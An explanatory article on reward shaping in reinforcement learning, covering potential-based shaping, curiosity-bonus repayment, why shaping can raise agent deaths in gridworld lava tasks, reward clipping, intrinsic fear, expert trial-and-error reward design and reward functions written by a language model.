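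They tested the method on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and bad advice that gave the agent 1 for moving away from it. The agent never learned the best policy, and more exploration didn't help. This is because, with a discount factor of γ = 0.3, an agent next to the goal earns 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, in advice rewards by stepping away and back forever, but only 1 by stepping into the goal.

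Adding the current potential back whenever the agent chooses an action restores the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In the same test, the corrected agent found the best policy despite the bad advice. But with good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential of a recommended action becomes more and more negative during training, so adding it back subtracts more than earlier shaping rewards had added, which discourages the agent from following the advice.

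Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the original reward alone and learns the advice values separately. It chooses actions by combining the two, with a weight on the advice that falls steadily from 1 to 0. In the two-by-two grid, the PIES agent found the best policy whether the advice was good or bad. In a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, it learned faster with good advice than an agent without advice did.

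The guarantee holds because the advice eventually stops affecting the agent, but the agent then needs enough further training to correct any bad habits. The researchers also chose how quickly to fade out the advice based on whether it was good or bad. In the small grid, the weight reached 0 after 5 episodes for the bad advice and after 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance.

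### Paying back a curiosity bonus

Many agents receive a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar states or for seeing something they failed to predict. This helps when the task reward is rare, but it can distract the agent. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent with such a bonus kept watching a screen that showed random images. Curiosity bonuses usually depend on the agent's history, so a designer can't write them as differences between fixed potentials.

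Forbes and colleagues' solution, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), gives the agent its bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. The deduction is larger than the original bonuses to offset discounting. For a bonus received on the first step of a 640-step episode at γ = 0.995, the deduction is about 25 times the original amount. The discounted bonuses and deduction then add up to 0 in every episode, whatever the agent did.

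The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but rewards for keeping many future options open generally don't. A more general method, *generalized reward matching*, can cancel each bonus earlier, for example 10 steps after the agent receives it.

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in a MiniGrid task where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. In one setting, the agent earned a bonus of 0.025 for its first visit to a square in an episode, half of that for the second, a third for the third, and so on. Delaying the goal by one step reduces the agent's return by at most 0.005 at γ = 0.995, while staying in a new square for a second step earns 0.0125. An agent that keeps its bonuses therefore gets a higher return by delaying the goal. The table gives the results for this setting.

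| Curiosity bonus | Training steps needed | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | 635 |
| Kept | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Did not learn | 635 |
| Repaid at the end, average bonus subtracted first | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The agent that kept its bonuses took a longer route, about 62 steps compared with about 36 for others. Taking the bonuses back after 10 steps gave both fast learning and a short route. The differences in learning speed are less certain than those in route length, because each row appears to come from a single training run.

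One agent never learned the task, even though its shaping rewards were guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Its bonuses were always positive, and the repayment at the end of the episode was large. Forbes and colleagues had warned that such an agent may at first learn to treat states near the end of an episode as bad, and the goal in this task is one of those states. Subtracting the average bonus at each step avoids the problem by making the expected repayment 0.

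Bahrpeyma's survey describes later work that relaxes some of the conditions. ADOPS, a 2025 method from Forbes's group, uses the agent's value estimates to adjust any bonus that would make a worse action look best. It did better than earlier potential-based corrections on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, but its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. Also in 2025, Lidayan and colleagues studied potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced. If such a potential only rises during training and stays below a fixed limit, the policy's true return eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible.

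### A flawed reward stays flawed

These guarantees preserve the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy leads to the agent's death. In the earlier Health Gathering example with a movement bonus of 3, running was worth 151 and staying safe 100. If the designer treats that bonus as part of the original reward and adds shaping based on a potential that is 50 at the start, both values fall by 50, to 101 and 50. Running is still ahead by 51, as it would be with any other potential.

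The same is true of the step penalty of 0.3 that made the lava the best choice in the gridworld. Potentials that rise toward the goal might help the agent find the goal sooner, but once it had learned the value of both routes, it would still choose the lava.

A designer might try to protect the agent by giving every living state a potential of 1,000 and death a potential of 0. At γ = 0.99, the agent then loses 1,000 on the fatal step, but it also loses 10 on every step it survives, for a discounted total of 1,000 if it lives forever. The previous section found that an agent under a step penalty is indifferent between living and dying at these values. The potential therefore adds no incentive to survive, and any lasting preference for survival has to come from an alive bonus, a death penalty or some other term in the original reward.

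The best policy also depends on which terms the designer counts as part of the original reward. If the movement bonus in Health Gathering was only meant to encourage exploration, the designer could replace it with potentials based on position. Running would then be worth 0 and staying safe 100, minus the same starting potential in both cases, so the best policy would be to stay alive.

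## Why can deaths rise in training even when the best policy is unchanged?

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent may die more often while learning that policy. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies over a whole episode, but it can greatly change the rewards over single steps and short stretches, which are what learning algorithms respond to.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect in 160 training runs. Their agents learned with PPO on two 9-by-9 MiniGrid boards, with the start and goal in opposite corners. A line with a single gap crosses each board, formed by a wall in SimpleCrossing and by lava in LavaCrossing. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only a nearby area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination of reward, board and view that they tested, and they registered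 their main comparisons in advance.

### A bonus for stepping into lava

One of their potentials was the straight-line distance to the goal, with a minus sign, divided by the distance at the start. It is −1 at the start, −0.5 halfway and close to 0 beside the goal. The goal and the lava both have a potential of 0, as the rule for terminal states requires. Halfway to the goal, with γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

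- for the best step toward the goal, 0.99 × (−0.38) + 0.5 = 0.12
- for a step into lava, 0.99 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.50

Entering the lava is still the wrong choice, because every course of action from here collects about 0.5 in discounted shaping reward, and only the route to the goal also earns the task reward. But an agent that dies gets the 0.5 immediately, while one that stays at this distance gets 0.005 per step and needs hundreds of steps to collect as much.

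With the settings used here, PPO gives a reward k steps ahead a weight of about 0.94ᵏ, so the weight halves about every 11 steps. For rewards further away, it relies on a learned estimate of each state's value. Early in training that estimate is close to 0, so lingering appears to be worth about 0.08 and dying 0.50.

For a learner with a table of values, by the equivalence that Wiewiora proved, this shaping amounts to a starting guess of −0.5 for being alive halfway to the goal and 0 for being dead. Training corrects the guess eventually, but until then death looks like an improvement. (In the lava gridworld of the previous section, the potentials were positive, so the fatal step lost 0.60 instead of gaining anything.)

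*Reward Machines* (2020) had already described this danger. In its example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, and breaking one ends the episode. With negative potentials, the agent earns an extra 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards. Shaping still helped ordinary Q-learning on this kind of task, perhaps because the agents' Q-values started at 2, so an action that earned 0.9 and ended the episode soon looked worse than actions the agent hadn't tried.

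The table shows results on the lava board. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps. The learning score is the success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over all of training. Path distance is the length of the shortest route around the lava.

| View | Potential | Early deaths | Learning score | Final success | Runs that never learned |
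|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | None | 22.5% | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line distance | 53.3% | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line distance, lower beside lava | 56.3% | 0.47 | 64% | 1 of 10 |
| 7 × 7 | Path distance | 28.9% | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 |
| 5 × 5 | None | 18.7% | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 |
| 5 × 5 | Straight-line distance | 58.2% | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 |
| 5 × 5 | Path distance | 43.0% | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 |

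Straight-line shaping more than doubled the early death rate with the larger view and tripled it with the smaller one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted an increase from the formula, but they class the death rates as exploratory because their registered tests compared only learning scores and the effect of view size. The increase with the smaller view is still clear, at 39 percentage points (95% interval 30 to 48). The increase with path-distance shaping and the larger view, from 22.5% to 28.9%, is much less certain.

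A likely reason straight-line distance was deadlier than path distance is that the straight line to the goal usually crosses the lava away from the gap. The agent earns shaping reward for walking up to the lava, where it is one step from a much larger reward. The size of that larger reward can't explain the difference, because a step into lava from halfway earns about 0.5 with path distance too.

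The third row of the table shows an attempt to warn the agent by lowering the potential by a further 0.118 on squares beside lava. This made no detectable difference to learning, and deaths did not fall. An agent loses about 0.118 when it approaches the lava but gets it back when it steps in, because the potential returns to 0. The gap is also beside lava, so the only safe way across has the same penalty.

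### More deaths but faster learning

Shaping with path distance raised early deaths but still gave the best results on the lava board. Its learning score was higher than the unshaped agent's by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one, and higher than the score for straight-line distance by 0.39 and 0.34, respectively. All four registered comparisons were significant at the usual threshold, the first only barely (p = 0.0499). Straight-line distance did not differ detectably from no shaping.

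In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of the unshaped agent's episodes ended in lava, but after about 100,000 steps it mostly failed by running out of time. In 88% of those timeouts, it never crossed the lava line. It had learned to avoid the lava without finding the gap. Shaping with path distance leads the agent straight to the gap. At the end of training with the larger view, 6% of episodes with path distance ran out of time before the agent crossed the lava line, compared with 23% with straight-line distance.

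Whether the better agent is worth the extra deaths depends on how much harm a death does. In a simulator the extra deaths do almost no harm, and a designer who rejected path distance because of its early death rate would lose the best agent. With a physical robot, each of those deaths could break the machine.

On the wall board, where nothing can kill the agent, shaping could add little because unshaped agents already learned the task. With the smaller view, shaping with straight-line distance slowed learning, and 3 of the 10 agents shaped with path distance never learned the task. Those three moved in loops until time ran out, while the other seven finished with success rates of 94% to 100%.

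Negative potentials seemed to explain the loops. An agent that stands still at the starting distance earns 0.01 per step, or 3.24 undiscounted over the 324 steps allowed. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, so that standing still lost reward instead. Two of ten agents still never learned, compared with none of the unshaped agents, and the others looped about as often as before. The small reward for waiting therefore can't be the whole cause. The researchers suggest that the agent may be unable to estimate shaped values from such a small view, or that the software's rescaling of rewards may interfere, but they tested neither explanation. They designed this experiment after seeing the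 loops, so it is exploratory, and ten runs are too few to be conclusive.

Nobody tried the shifted potential on the lava board. Halfway to the goal, the agent would lose 0.5 for stepping into lava instead of gaining 0.5. But on a 12-step route, it would also lose about 0.92 on the last step into the goal, nearly as much as the task's reward for arriving. Early in training, the shift would therefore discourage every ending, whether in lava or at the goal.

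A shift in the other direction can attract agents to the wrong ending. In one gridworld, Müller and Kudenko gave agents −1 per step and lowered the potentials by about 20 to offset that penalty. Every ending, including a timeout, then earned about 20 more in shaping reward. Some agents learned the task very quickly, but others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out and did not find the goal before training ended.

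Shaping can also make an agent too cautious. *RECREG* (2026), which studies how to keep agents safe while they learn, reports that shaping with an automatically computed potential led one algorithm to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. Shaping based on cycles instead improved both safety and task performance in the same gridworld.

Potential-based shaping slowed some agents and led others to die early in training, but most of them eventually learned. By contrast, all 20 agents failed when trained with the bonus described earlier, which used the same straight-line distance but did not penalize retreat.

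### Distance rewards that lead into dead ends

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied a simpler distance reward. At the end of an episode, the agent gets 1 if it has reached the goal and otherwise loses an amount equal to its remaining distance. Reaching the goal still gives the highest possible reward, so the best outcome is the same as without the distance term, even though this isn't potential-based shaping.

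In one experiment, agents trained with PPO had to solve a maze where the way to the goal at first leads away from it. In five runs, the agent never reached the goal. It learned to follow a corridor that ended close to the goal and stayed there, since any small change to its route left it further away. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze failed in the same way at the wall between it and the goal.

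An agent can get stuck even when no walls block its way. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, switching them on and off to reproduce a picture. Its distance from the goal was the number of wrong pixels. A beginner that switches pixels at random usually makes the picture worse, so the agent quickly learned never to switch any. In a building task in the game Minecraft, agents stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes. These agents resemble the two-legged figure that stood still to collect its alive bonus, because they too avoided an action that is essential to the task but loses a beginner more reward than it gains.

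The remedy proposed by Trott and colleagues, called Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start toward the same goal. If neither succeeds, each attempt earns

the smaller of 0 and (distance from the other attempt's end point − distance from the goal)

Suppose one attempt stops at the dead end, 3 units from the goal. A second attempt that stops 4 units from the goal gets −3 if it ends 1 unit from where the first stopped, and 0 if it ends 6 units away. The agent earns more for stopping farther from the first attempt, even when that brings it no closer to the goal. The method also usually leaves the attempt that ended closer to the goal out of training unless it succeeded, because it is the most likely to be stuck.

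With this change, the agents reached the goal in all five runs of both mazes. A curiosity bonus without any distance reward succeeded in one run of five in the first maze and two of five in the second. The method has to start two attempts under identical conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often hard elsewhere. In the longest U-shaped mazes, it worked only when the setting for leaving out the closer attempt was carefully chosen. None of these tasks involved death. In a task that did, an agent rewarded for ending up somewhere new might well die in places it hadn't reached before.

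### Frequent bonuses and rare deaths

An agent may receive a bonus on every step but die only once in thousands of steps. In the lava study, PPO updated the policy after every 1,024 steps. If running earned a small bonus and carried a 0.01% risk of death per step, about 90% of updates would use data with no deaths.

In the earlier Health Gathering example, dying reduced the agent's return by 199, so this risk reduces it by about 0.02 per step on average. A bonus of 0.01 for running is too small to make up for that. But nine in ten updates contain the bonus and no deaths, and each of them makes running more likely. The remaining update contains a death, which should outweigh the other nine, but PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy. An agent could therefore learn to run even though the reward function favours staying safe.

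*Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a gridworld with a similar trap. Rewards of 0.001 are scattered across the middle of the map, and a reward of 1 is in the far corner. The episode ends as soon as the agent collects any reward, so an agent that takes a small one misses the reward that is 1,000 times as large.

### When clipping shrinks the death penalty

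Training software often changes the rewards before the agent learns from them. The best-known method, *reward clipping*, replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. It became common in Atari research with DQN because it let the same training settings work across games with very different scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns at least 100, but each earns 1 after clipping.

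Clipping rewards can change the best action from a safe one to a risky one. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step for running and nothing for standing still, running carries a 1% risk of death per step, and the death penalty is 100. At γ = 0.99, running is worth about −25, so the agent should stand still. Clipping leaves the bonus at 0.5 but cuts the penalty to 1, which makes running worth about +25. A designer can't find this problem by reading only the original reward function.

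Agarwal, Hope and Sycara (2018) ran into this problem in *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress*. Space Fortress is an arcade-style game that psychologists use to study how people acquire skills. The player flies a ship around a fortress and shoots at it, losing 100 points when the ship is destroyed and 2 for each missile fired. Clipping reduces both penalties to 1 point. The ship returns after each loss and the game runs for three minutes, so the penalty is the main reason to avoid losing the ship.

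The researchers kept clipping because the large rewards made training unstable, but they cut the missile penalty to 0.05 and added two rewards to guide the agent toward destroying the fortress. Their best agent for the easier version of the game, in which the ship aims itself, then averaged 2,732 points under the original rules. When they restored the missile penalty of 2 and changed nothing else, the same kind of agent scored −5,470, equivalent to losing the ship about 55 times in three minutes, and never destroyed the fortress.

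Clipping can also exaggerate danger. In the Atari game Pitfall, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), treasures are rare and earn 2,000 to 5,000 points, while penalties are common and can be as small as 1 point. With clipping, one small penalty cancels the reward for a treasure, which makes learning nearly impossible. *Go-Explore* instead multiplied every reward by 0.001, which kept the rewards in proportion.

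Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, but clipping can. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if every reward in a game is larger than 1, an agent trained with clipping maximises how often it scores, regardless of how much. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that this has done little harm in Atari because, in many of the games, collecting as many rewards as possible is a good strategy whatever their size. That explanation doesn't apply to a task with one large death penalty and many small bonuses.

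Many designers use both methods without choosing to. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) reports that the standard implementation of PPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, then clips the result, usually at 5 or 10 in either direction. If that standard deviation is 5, a death penalty of 100 becomes 20, and a limit of 10 cuts it to half its intended weight. An alive bonus of 1 becomes 0.2 and is not clipped. The wrapper used in the lava study sets this limit with the clip_reward parameter, documented in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*. That study had no death penalty, but a designer who adds one should check whether it exceeds the limit after scaling.

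Without clipping, rare extreme rewards can spoil the agent's value estimates. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to settle at a target, with a penalty for the square of its speed error. With the full penalty, the arm stayed at the target for at most 0.008 seconds. When that term was capped, the arm stayed for 9.46 seconds, and the error in its value estimates fell by a factor of seven. Each result comes from a single training run. Capping only the term that produces extreme values would let a designer leave the death penalty at full size.

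*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* offers a different solution, Pop-Art, which rescales the values the network learns to predict and leaves the rewards unchanged. It kept update sizes more consistent across games than clipping did. The agent did worse in some games without clipping, because restoring the true differences between rewards changed the problem it had to solve.

### Agents that forget what killed them

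Even a large death penalty that hasn't been reduced can stop working once the agent has learned to avoid death. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes this cycle in DQN, which learns from a memory of recent steps. As the agent gets better at staying alive, new safe steps push the old deaths out of that memory. The network then has no examples of the danger, and further training can change its estimates for dangerous situations until the agent enters them again.

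Müller and Kudenko's DQN agents, for instance, stored at most 50,000 steps, so after that many steps without a fall, the memory would contain no falls. In the Mario experiment, the designers blamed DQN's failure on the opposite problem, too many deaths in memory. Keeping every step doesn't solve the problem of forgetting, since deaths become a tiny fraction of the total. An agent that stores a separate value for each state in a table doesn't forget in this way, because updating one state's value doesn't change the others.

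Lipton and colleagues built a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. The player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by about 0.01 per step. The reward for each step equals the position, but a player who passes 1 falls off and the episode ends. A player who starts in the middle and always moves right earns a total of about 38 before falling. Hovering at 0.9 earns as much in 42 steps and can continue indefinitely.

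The DQN agent soon learned to stay on the slope. With further training, it ended up moving right whatever its position, and it kept dying periodically. The reward function favours survival here, so this is a failure of learning, but the height bonus is why the agent errs towards the edge. Rewards rise all the way to the edge, and without recent falls in its replay memory, the network has no data to correct a prediction that they keep rising beyond it.

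The proposed remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that predicts whether the agent will die within the next few steps. Whenever the agent dies, the algorithm stores the states just before the death in a danger memory, which it never empties. Half of the second network's training examples come from that memory and half from a memory of safe states, so deaths never become rare in its training. The algorithm subtracts the predicted probability of death, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the values the agent learns.

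In Adventure Seeker, agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. They also did far better than plain DQN at balancing a pole on a cart. Training plain DQN more often on its past deaths did not help, so the warning a few steps ahead seems to matter. A five-step warning was too short for some pole-balancing runs, which kept failing because the pole could no longer be saved, so the researchers extended it to 20 steps.

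Results on three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a death, were more mixed. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, plain DQN never scored in the time allowed, but the agents with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often as before. The researchers suggest that these agents may have found a policy that accepts deaths to score more points, in which case the fear penalty was too small to prevent it.

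Intrinsic fear is not potential-based, so it can change the best policy. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in a danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most ε times the penalty's weight. For ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 with the weight of 0.5 used for Atari, but could be 0.4 with the weight of 40 used for Adventure Seeker, a large share of the maximum of 1. This bound is of little use where the best route passes close to danger, as it does through the gap in the lava, because an accurate fear network would penalise the only way across.

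The second network also has to be trained on deaths before it can predict them. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. They gave the agent a few short image sequences leading to danger and added a network that compares its latest views with those examples, giving a larger penalty for a closer match. They tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene where a fatal mistake ends the episode without any negative reward, and report that the agent learned to avoid the danger and solve the task. The outcome depended on how close a match had to be before the penalty applied, and some settings produced avoidance so broad that the researchers compare it to an anxiety disorder.

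## How do people and language models come to write such rewards?

Designers usually write reward functions by trial and error. They choose bonuses and penalties, train an agent, watch what it does, and change the numbers until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then studied the results of this practice, first in simulations and then by watching experts at work.

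### Good for one learner, bad for another

Their test task was Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. A meal satisfies the agent's hunger for one step, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty and having to return to the water. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true measure of performance is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking matters only because it lets the agent eat.

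A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the true measure exactly. A designer might also reward the agent for not being thirsty, since it has to drink before it can eat.

Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions, leaving out those that plainly favoured drinking over eating. They trained Q-learning agents with each one at several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the reward functions by the agents' true performance. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings from different settings agreed by only 0.04 to 0.12, which suggests that how well a reward function works depends on the settings. Each performance score averaged just ten runs, so chance differences between runs probably explain part of the disagreement.

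Some differences were too large for that. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 400,000 training steps, agents spent about 94,000 steps free of hunger at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. A likely reason is that a reward of −1 per step adds up to −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, so value estimates that start near 0 take much longer to become accurate at the higher γ.

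A reward function can also suit one algorithm and fail with another. In the most extreme case among 107 reward functions, agents trained with DDQN, a variant of DQN, spent 232,055 steps free of hunger, while agents trained with A2C spent only 107 steps. When the researchers repeated this comparison 30 more times, the gap narrowed to roughly 139,000 steps versus 15,000. They call such a reward function *overfitted* to a learner. A designer who tunes the reward values by watching one agent may have to start again after changing the algorithm or the discount factor.

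### Thirty experts and a small gridworld

For the second part of the study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a bonus for the ten best agents. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

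Each submitted reward function required choosing just four numbers. The researchers then calculated the best policy under each one and checked whether it was also best by the true measure. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions passed, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A DDQN agent was free of hunger for 138,092 steps with one participant's earlier reward function, but for 1,031 with the final one. The test was strict, though, because a gain of four steps per episode counted as clearly better, and the researchers didn't use the algorithm the participant had chosen, which the final reward function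 may have suited well.

### Why rating each state goes wrong

Most participants (83%) chose the rewards by judging how good each situation was. One assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They assigned 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

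Each rating looks sensible by itself, but the agent maximises their sum, so how long it can stay in a situation matters as much as how good that situation is. Another participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 on every step. An agent that goes for food spends part of its time walking back thirsty. The table gives a rough calculation of the average undiscounted reward per step, including trips on which the agent becomes thirsty early and has to turn back.

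| Steps between water and food | Stay at the water | Go back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

The agent does best to fetch the food when it is three steps away, but to stay at the water and go hungry when it is nine steps away. A designer who tested only the shorter distance would miss this problem.

The participant who wrote this reward function had noticed the danger. They remarked that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but they still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. Only about 30% of participants commented on how rewards accumulate.

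The same habit can lead to survival failures like those in earlier sections. An alive bonus of 5 left the Walker2D figure standing still, and a movement bonus of 3 outweighed a death penalty of 100.

### When the best training reward isn't the objective

Singh and colleagues had used the same gridworld to argue that designers should sometimes train on a reward other than the true objective. They distinguished between an agent's reward, which it learns from, and its *fitness*, the designer's measure of how well it has done. Fitness in Hungry Thirsty was again the number of steps free of hunger, but over a single life of 75,000 steps. They searched 3,240 reward functions for the one that gave Q-learning agents the highest fitness.

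Many reward functions that included thirst beat every reward function based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, with positive rewards whenever it wasn't hungry. Being thirsty as well as hungry therefore lowered the agent's reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. An agent with unlimited time could have learned the value of water from a reward based on hunger alone, but these agents learned it sooner when thirst also affected the reward.

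Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around that value beat the best reward based on hunger. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time but rewarded this so heavily that the agent didn't eat often enough. The best reward function avoided this problem because a hungry agent standing at the water still lost 0.01 per step.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes the same balance in a second gridworld, where the agent has to open a box and eat the food inside before the food escapes. The best reward function included a small incentive to open boxes. Other reward functions made the agent open boxes even more often, but it then didn't take the time to eat.

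In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) showed that a separate training reward helps because the learner is limited. Their agent searched for worms at the ends of three corridors, planning a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible, and the training reward could include a bonus for actions the agent hadn't taken recently. Without planning, the agent moved at random whatever the reward. With eight or more steps of planning, it could always plan a route to a worm, and the plain reward for eating was as good as any. Between these extremes, the bonus helped, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning.

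It helped even more when the agent couldn't see the worm from a distance. When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate one every 167. With the best training reward, it ate one every 13 steps. That reward weighted the bonus for trying something new at 0.99 and eating at only 0.15.

This is consistent with the warnings against shaping, given the method. Singh, Sorg and their colleagues knew the true objective, scored every candidate reward function by it, and simulated the learner they meant to use. If the plain objective is among the candidates and the scores are accurate, the winner of such a search scores at least as well as the plain objective. A designer who tries four reward functions and judges them by eye could pick one that does worse.

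The result also doesn't carry over to a better learner. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth. If a designer improves the agent and keeps the old bonus, the agent may no longer need the bonus and may be able to exploit it. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one as a setting of the learning algorithm. Designers can then change the second reward along with the algorithm and keep using the first to measure success.

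### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions too, as short programs that run after every step of training. For *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write rewards from descriptions of several MiniGrid tasks, then trained PPO agents on those rewards for 3,000 episodes. The agent has to pass through a gap in a line of lava in LavaGap, and find a key and unlock a door in DoorKey and KeyCorridor. The table shows the percentage of the last 100 episodes in which the agent succeeded, with the standard deviation across ten seeds, each of which had its own machine-written reward function.

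| Reward | LavaGap | DoorKey (8 × 8) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 11.7 ± 5.3 |
| Language model, one attempt | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 |
| Language model, after refinement | 54.4 ± 13.7 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 86.7 ± 28.5 |
| Written by hand | 63.1 ± 15.6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |

In the lava task, a reward the language model wrote in one attempt lowered the agents' success rate by 26 points compared with training without the model's help. Refining the reward recovered 16 of those points. With ten seeds and this much spread, the 26-point drop is probably real, but the remaining 10-point gap could be chance. The results don't separate deaths in the lava from episodes that ran out of time, so we can't tell whether the machine-written rewards made agents die more often or only run out of time more often.

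In the two key tasks, agents rarely succeeded without shaping. Machine-written rewards helped a great deal on average, but the result depended heavily on which reward function the model wrote. The researchers trained agents with every combination of five DoorKey reward functions and five training seeds, and estimated that differences between the reward functions accounted for 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%).

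Two faults recurred. The first, which Wang and colleagues call *reward flooding*, is a bonus that accumulates whether or not the agent completes the task. One DoorKey reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. At γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps walking can collect a discounted total of up to 2.0, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. Another reward function gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key, which rewarded it for carrying the key around.

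The second fault was misreading the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but some reward functions treated the numbers as compass directions. Others relied on information that the environment didn't provide. A third fault, bonuses too small to guide the agent, was rarer.

### Does the repair loop work?

To refine a reward function, the software trains an agent with it for 500 episodes and checks the results against simple rules. If the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns that the bonus is accumulating without the agent completing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. A third rule detects stalled learning, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in these short runs. The language model then receives its old code, the results and any warnings,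 and writes a new version. This repeats up to three times, stopping early if the success rate reaches 95%.

In one DoorKey run, the first version of the reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. Agents succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. By the last round, the model had removed the bonus for holding the key, kept the two one-time bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

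The researchers' own controls make it doubtful that the specific warnings caused the large average gains. A second chance alone was not enough, since DoorKey fell to 68.6% and KeyCorridor to 11.5% when the model received only the success rate and average reward, with a request to improve. But when the model also received a fixed list of common faults, with no indication of which one it had made, the figures were 87.6% and 70.7%, too close to the full method's to distinguish with ten seeds. Writing three reward functions independently and keeping the best gave 92.3% and 60.1%, also statistically indistinguishable from the full method.

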